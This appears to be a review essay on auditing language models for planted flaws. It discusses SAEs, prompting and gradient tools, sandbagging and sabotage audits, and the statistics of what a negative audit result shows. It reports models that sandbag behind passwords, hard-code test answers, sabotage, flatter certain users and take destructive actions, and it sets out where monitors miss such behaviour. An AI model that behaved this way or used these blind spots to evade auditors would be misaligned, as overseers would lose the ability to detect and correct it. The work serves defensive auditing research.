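The three best tools have the model continue plain text, write the user's side of a conversation, or continue an answer whose first words someone else has chosen. None of them uses activations. A second language model supplies up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

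SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into scores for words, gave little benefit on any type of model. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The way the researchers prepared the SAE's output may have hidden some concepts. They ran each model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active latents at each token. Another language model then removed latents for syntax and discarded tokens whose remaining latents did not share a theme. If a behaviour appears only in certain conversations, its latents might not activate on general prompts, just as a rare sticker may be missing from ACE's 50 photographs. The theme filter also makes topics easier to find than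 concepts spread over unrelated-looking latents, which it would discard as noise. But without filtering, the lists were too long and noisy for the agent to use.

SAEs clearly helped in one case. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight when given a list of SAE latents that included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

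In another case, the tool found relevant latents but the agent did not recognise what they meant. For the model that faked programming solutions, the list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model was hard-coding the expected answers.

No internal tool helped the agent audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had this model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's answers to different users and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions with weaker secrecy training.

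Sheshadri and colleagues also found a flaw that nobody had planted. Some models went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own answer. The researchers discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the investigations, without looking at any activations. They traced the flaw to a bug in the KTO training data, corrected it and retrained the models.

### Secrets that are inactive during the search

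A tool that reads activations can find a secret only while the model represents it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word they gave hints about, an encoded instruction they followed, and the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret.

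When the auditor saw the models' answers to ordinary questions, adding information from SAEs or the logit lens improved its guesses in most settings. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of latents, probably because these secrets were so specific.

The tools helped less when the prompts asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so the activations often contained no sign of it. Prefilling the answer with words such as "My secret is:" worked better, and the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost no method revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it.

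An auditor who found no latent for the user's gender during a refusal would therefore have learned little, because the same search with the same dictionary might have succeeded during a conversation about health.

### A topic is easier to find than a rule

Most of these secrets involve things with ordinary names, such as a word, a gender or AI regulation. The SAEs in both studies were trained on the original models, before anyone planted a secret. They could still help because the original models already had concepts such as "AI governance", so an auditor only had to notice that a familiar latent was unexpectedly active. A secret that connects familiar concepts in a new way might not make any single latent stand out.

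In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules instead of topics. Each of their 720 models, based on Gemma 2 2B, answered yes or no to a case described by ten fields. A model might agree to violate a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. The auditor saw ten cases with the model's answers and one tool's output for the same cases. It then had to work out the rule and predict the model's answers to other cases.

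The table gives results for models that were not trained to explain their decisions. The last column gives the auditor's score for identifying the fields in the rule.

| Tool | Correct predictions | F1 for the fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.4% |

A separate test checked how well each method's scores distinguished fields in the rule from other fields. Gradients measure how much the score for "yes" over "no" would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Scores from gradients and RelP, a related method, had an AUROC above 0.79, while scores from the SAE were at chance, about 0.50.

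The SAE may have failed because its latents mostly represent what a case contains. Every case mentions logging, so a latent for logging can be active whether or not the decision depends on logging. The rule is that dependence, which gradients measure directly. The SAE might still have a latent for the combined condition that this way of using it did not reveal.

Asking the models to explain themselves worked well only if they were honest. When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to state their true rule, the auditor's accuracy rose to 81.8%, higher than with any internal tool. It fell to 73.1%, lower than with no tool, when they trained the models to state a false rule.

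The results for SAEs are less negative in a more realistic test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models that answered medical questions. (A model organism is a model with a planted flaw.) The biases were toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Each bias links a patient's group to a decision, and neither the group nor the decision is suspicious alone.

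An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. For the racial bias, sparse autoencoders and two other internal tools each improved its results. For the age bias, one of those other tools, steering towards honesty, made its results worse. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias.

Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, another method for converting activations into words, on two models with the racial bias. For one model, the words included "minimal" and "minimizing" as well as "Asian", which suggested the link between group and treatment. For the other, the only relevant word was "Asian", which an auditor would already have seen in the question.

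### Planted and natural flaws

The way researchers plant a secret can also make it easier to find. In an early version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models only on data related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made the internal tools unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation reduced the problem. The researchers also expect that secrets which develop naturally may be more spread out and harder to find.

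*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) compared 61 small models trained in seven ways. How easily tools could find a behaviour depended strongly on the training method, and more realistic training often made behaviours harder to find. But unrealistic training does not always make them easier to find. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens worked best on those that had kept the most general knowledge, so damage from training may also hide a behaviour.

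It is therefore unclear how well success rates for planted secrets carry over to naturally occurring ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes.

### Internal features in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks, and some now include evidence from inside the model. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with SAE latents and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour.

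The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals, in which Anthropic covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and analyses the representations behind destructive actions. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, the latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware they were transgressive.

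The analyses of destructive actions start from behaviour that someone has already observed, so the researchers know which moments to examine and can check whether a latent affects the action. This is much easier than searching for an unknown concept, so success at it gives little evidence of how often such a search would miss something. Monitoring activations across many training runs is closer to that kind of search, but with latents labelled this way, researchers would mainly find concepts that already have a name.

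Negative findings vary in how strongly they are worded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", after noting that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. This describes only what the assessment found relative to an earlier model, and doesn't claim that Opus 5 has no such properties. The Mythos Preview card has a more strongly worded heading, "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", but it concerns hidden messages in the reasoning that the model writes out, a much narrower possibility than any concerning concept in its activations.

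### What finding nothing is worth

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the concept, and q the probability that the search finds the concept if it is there. Suppose there are no false alarms. An auditor can then find nothing either because the concept is present but missed, with probability p(1 − q), or because it is absent, with probability 1 − p. So the probability that the concept is there after the auditor finds nothing is

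p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the concept, and a search detects it in half of those. The search then finds the concept in 50 models and finds nothing in the other 950. Of those 950, 50 (5.3%) have the concept. The table shows how this percentage depends on q when p is 10%.

| Detection rate q | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
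| 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 0.58 (best tool in AuditBench) | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.22 (AuditBench's hardest models, average over tools) | 8.0% |
| 0 | 10% |

The AuditBench rates are generous, because the agent had ten guesses and a real auditor would not know which to believe.

If the search cannot find a concept, q is zero and even a thorough search doesn't change the probability. For other concepts, q depends on choices the auditor may have got wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty and data as reasons an SAE might lack a clean latent for something the model represents.

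An average q can also hide large differences in how often the search finds different kinds of concept. Suppose the 10% consists of a 5% chance of a dangerous topic, which the search finds 90% of the time, and a 5% chance of a dangerous relation, which it never finds. If the search finds nothing, the total probability falls to 5.8%, and the relation accounts for about 91% of that. The topic is nearly ruled out, but the probability of the relation rises slightly, from 5% to 5.2%.

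False alarms further weaken a clean result as evidence that the concept is absent. If f is the probability of an alarm when the concept is absent, the 1 − p in the denominator becomes (1 − p)(1 − f). When f equals q, the search is no better than chance, and a clean result leaves the probability at p.

This problem was severe in a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and cleared only the other sandbagger. Linear probes for deception correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the quirks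 also triggered them. SAEs showed some promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

Auditors also have to estimate q, usually from few tests. Suppose a tool finds all 14 of 14 planted concepts, as many as AuditBench has behaviours. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of 14 successes in a row is (1 − m)¹⁴. The largest miss rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

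(1 − m)¹⁴ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.19

At 95% confidence, the tool may miss up to about 19% of such concepts. If p is 10%, the probability that such a concept is present after the tool finds nothing could be as high as 2.1%. The tool would need 59 successes in a row to bring the upper limit on its miss rate below 5%.

Real tests often include only a few models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of Anthropic's audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all five correctly, but with only three saboteurs in the test, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%. The agent alone caught only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost in averages and summaries of about 2,100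 transcripts.

The calculation also assumes that the tested concepts are a random sample of the kind the auditor worries about. Finding 14 planted topics does not put an upper bound on how often a method misses relations, absences or concepts spread over many tokens. AuditBench has four models for each of its 14 behaviours, but these do not count as 56 independent tests, because the four models for each behaviour share a concept.

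### What behaviour and training data add

One reply is that serious audits don't rely on a dictionary alone. Auditors also test behaviour and, if they can, search the training data. These methods make up for much of what a dictionary misses, because a behavioural test can reveal a concept even when the auditor doesn't know how the network represents it. The preference for Anthropic's researchers was a relation between the user and the tone of the answer, and auditors found it by comparing answers, although no internal tool helped. Comparing answers to prompts with and without some detail could likewise reveal that a model responds to the detail's absence.

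Auditors can search the training data to find an objective that the model never mentions, as in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. This helps less if no document describes the behaviour, or if the harm comes from a combination of examples that each look harmless.

Further training can help even when the auditors don't find the concept. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Even with this method, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly.

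A second method adds less if it tends to miss the same concepts as the first. Suppose behavioural tests and a search of the activations each find half of all dangerous concepts. If their misses are independent, both methods miss a quarter of the concepts, and finding nothing lowers the probability that a model has a dangerous concept from 10% to 2.7%. If they miss the same half, finding nothing lowers it only to 5.3%, the same as with one method.

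Shared misses are likely for behaviour that appears only in rare situations, because if no test prompt creates the situation, the model may neither show the behaviour nor activate the concepts behind it. Taylor and colleagues also found that behavioural tests failed when a sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model. The auditor then depends more on the internals and has to get q from tests on concepts of the same kind.
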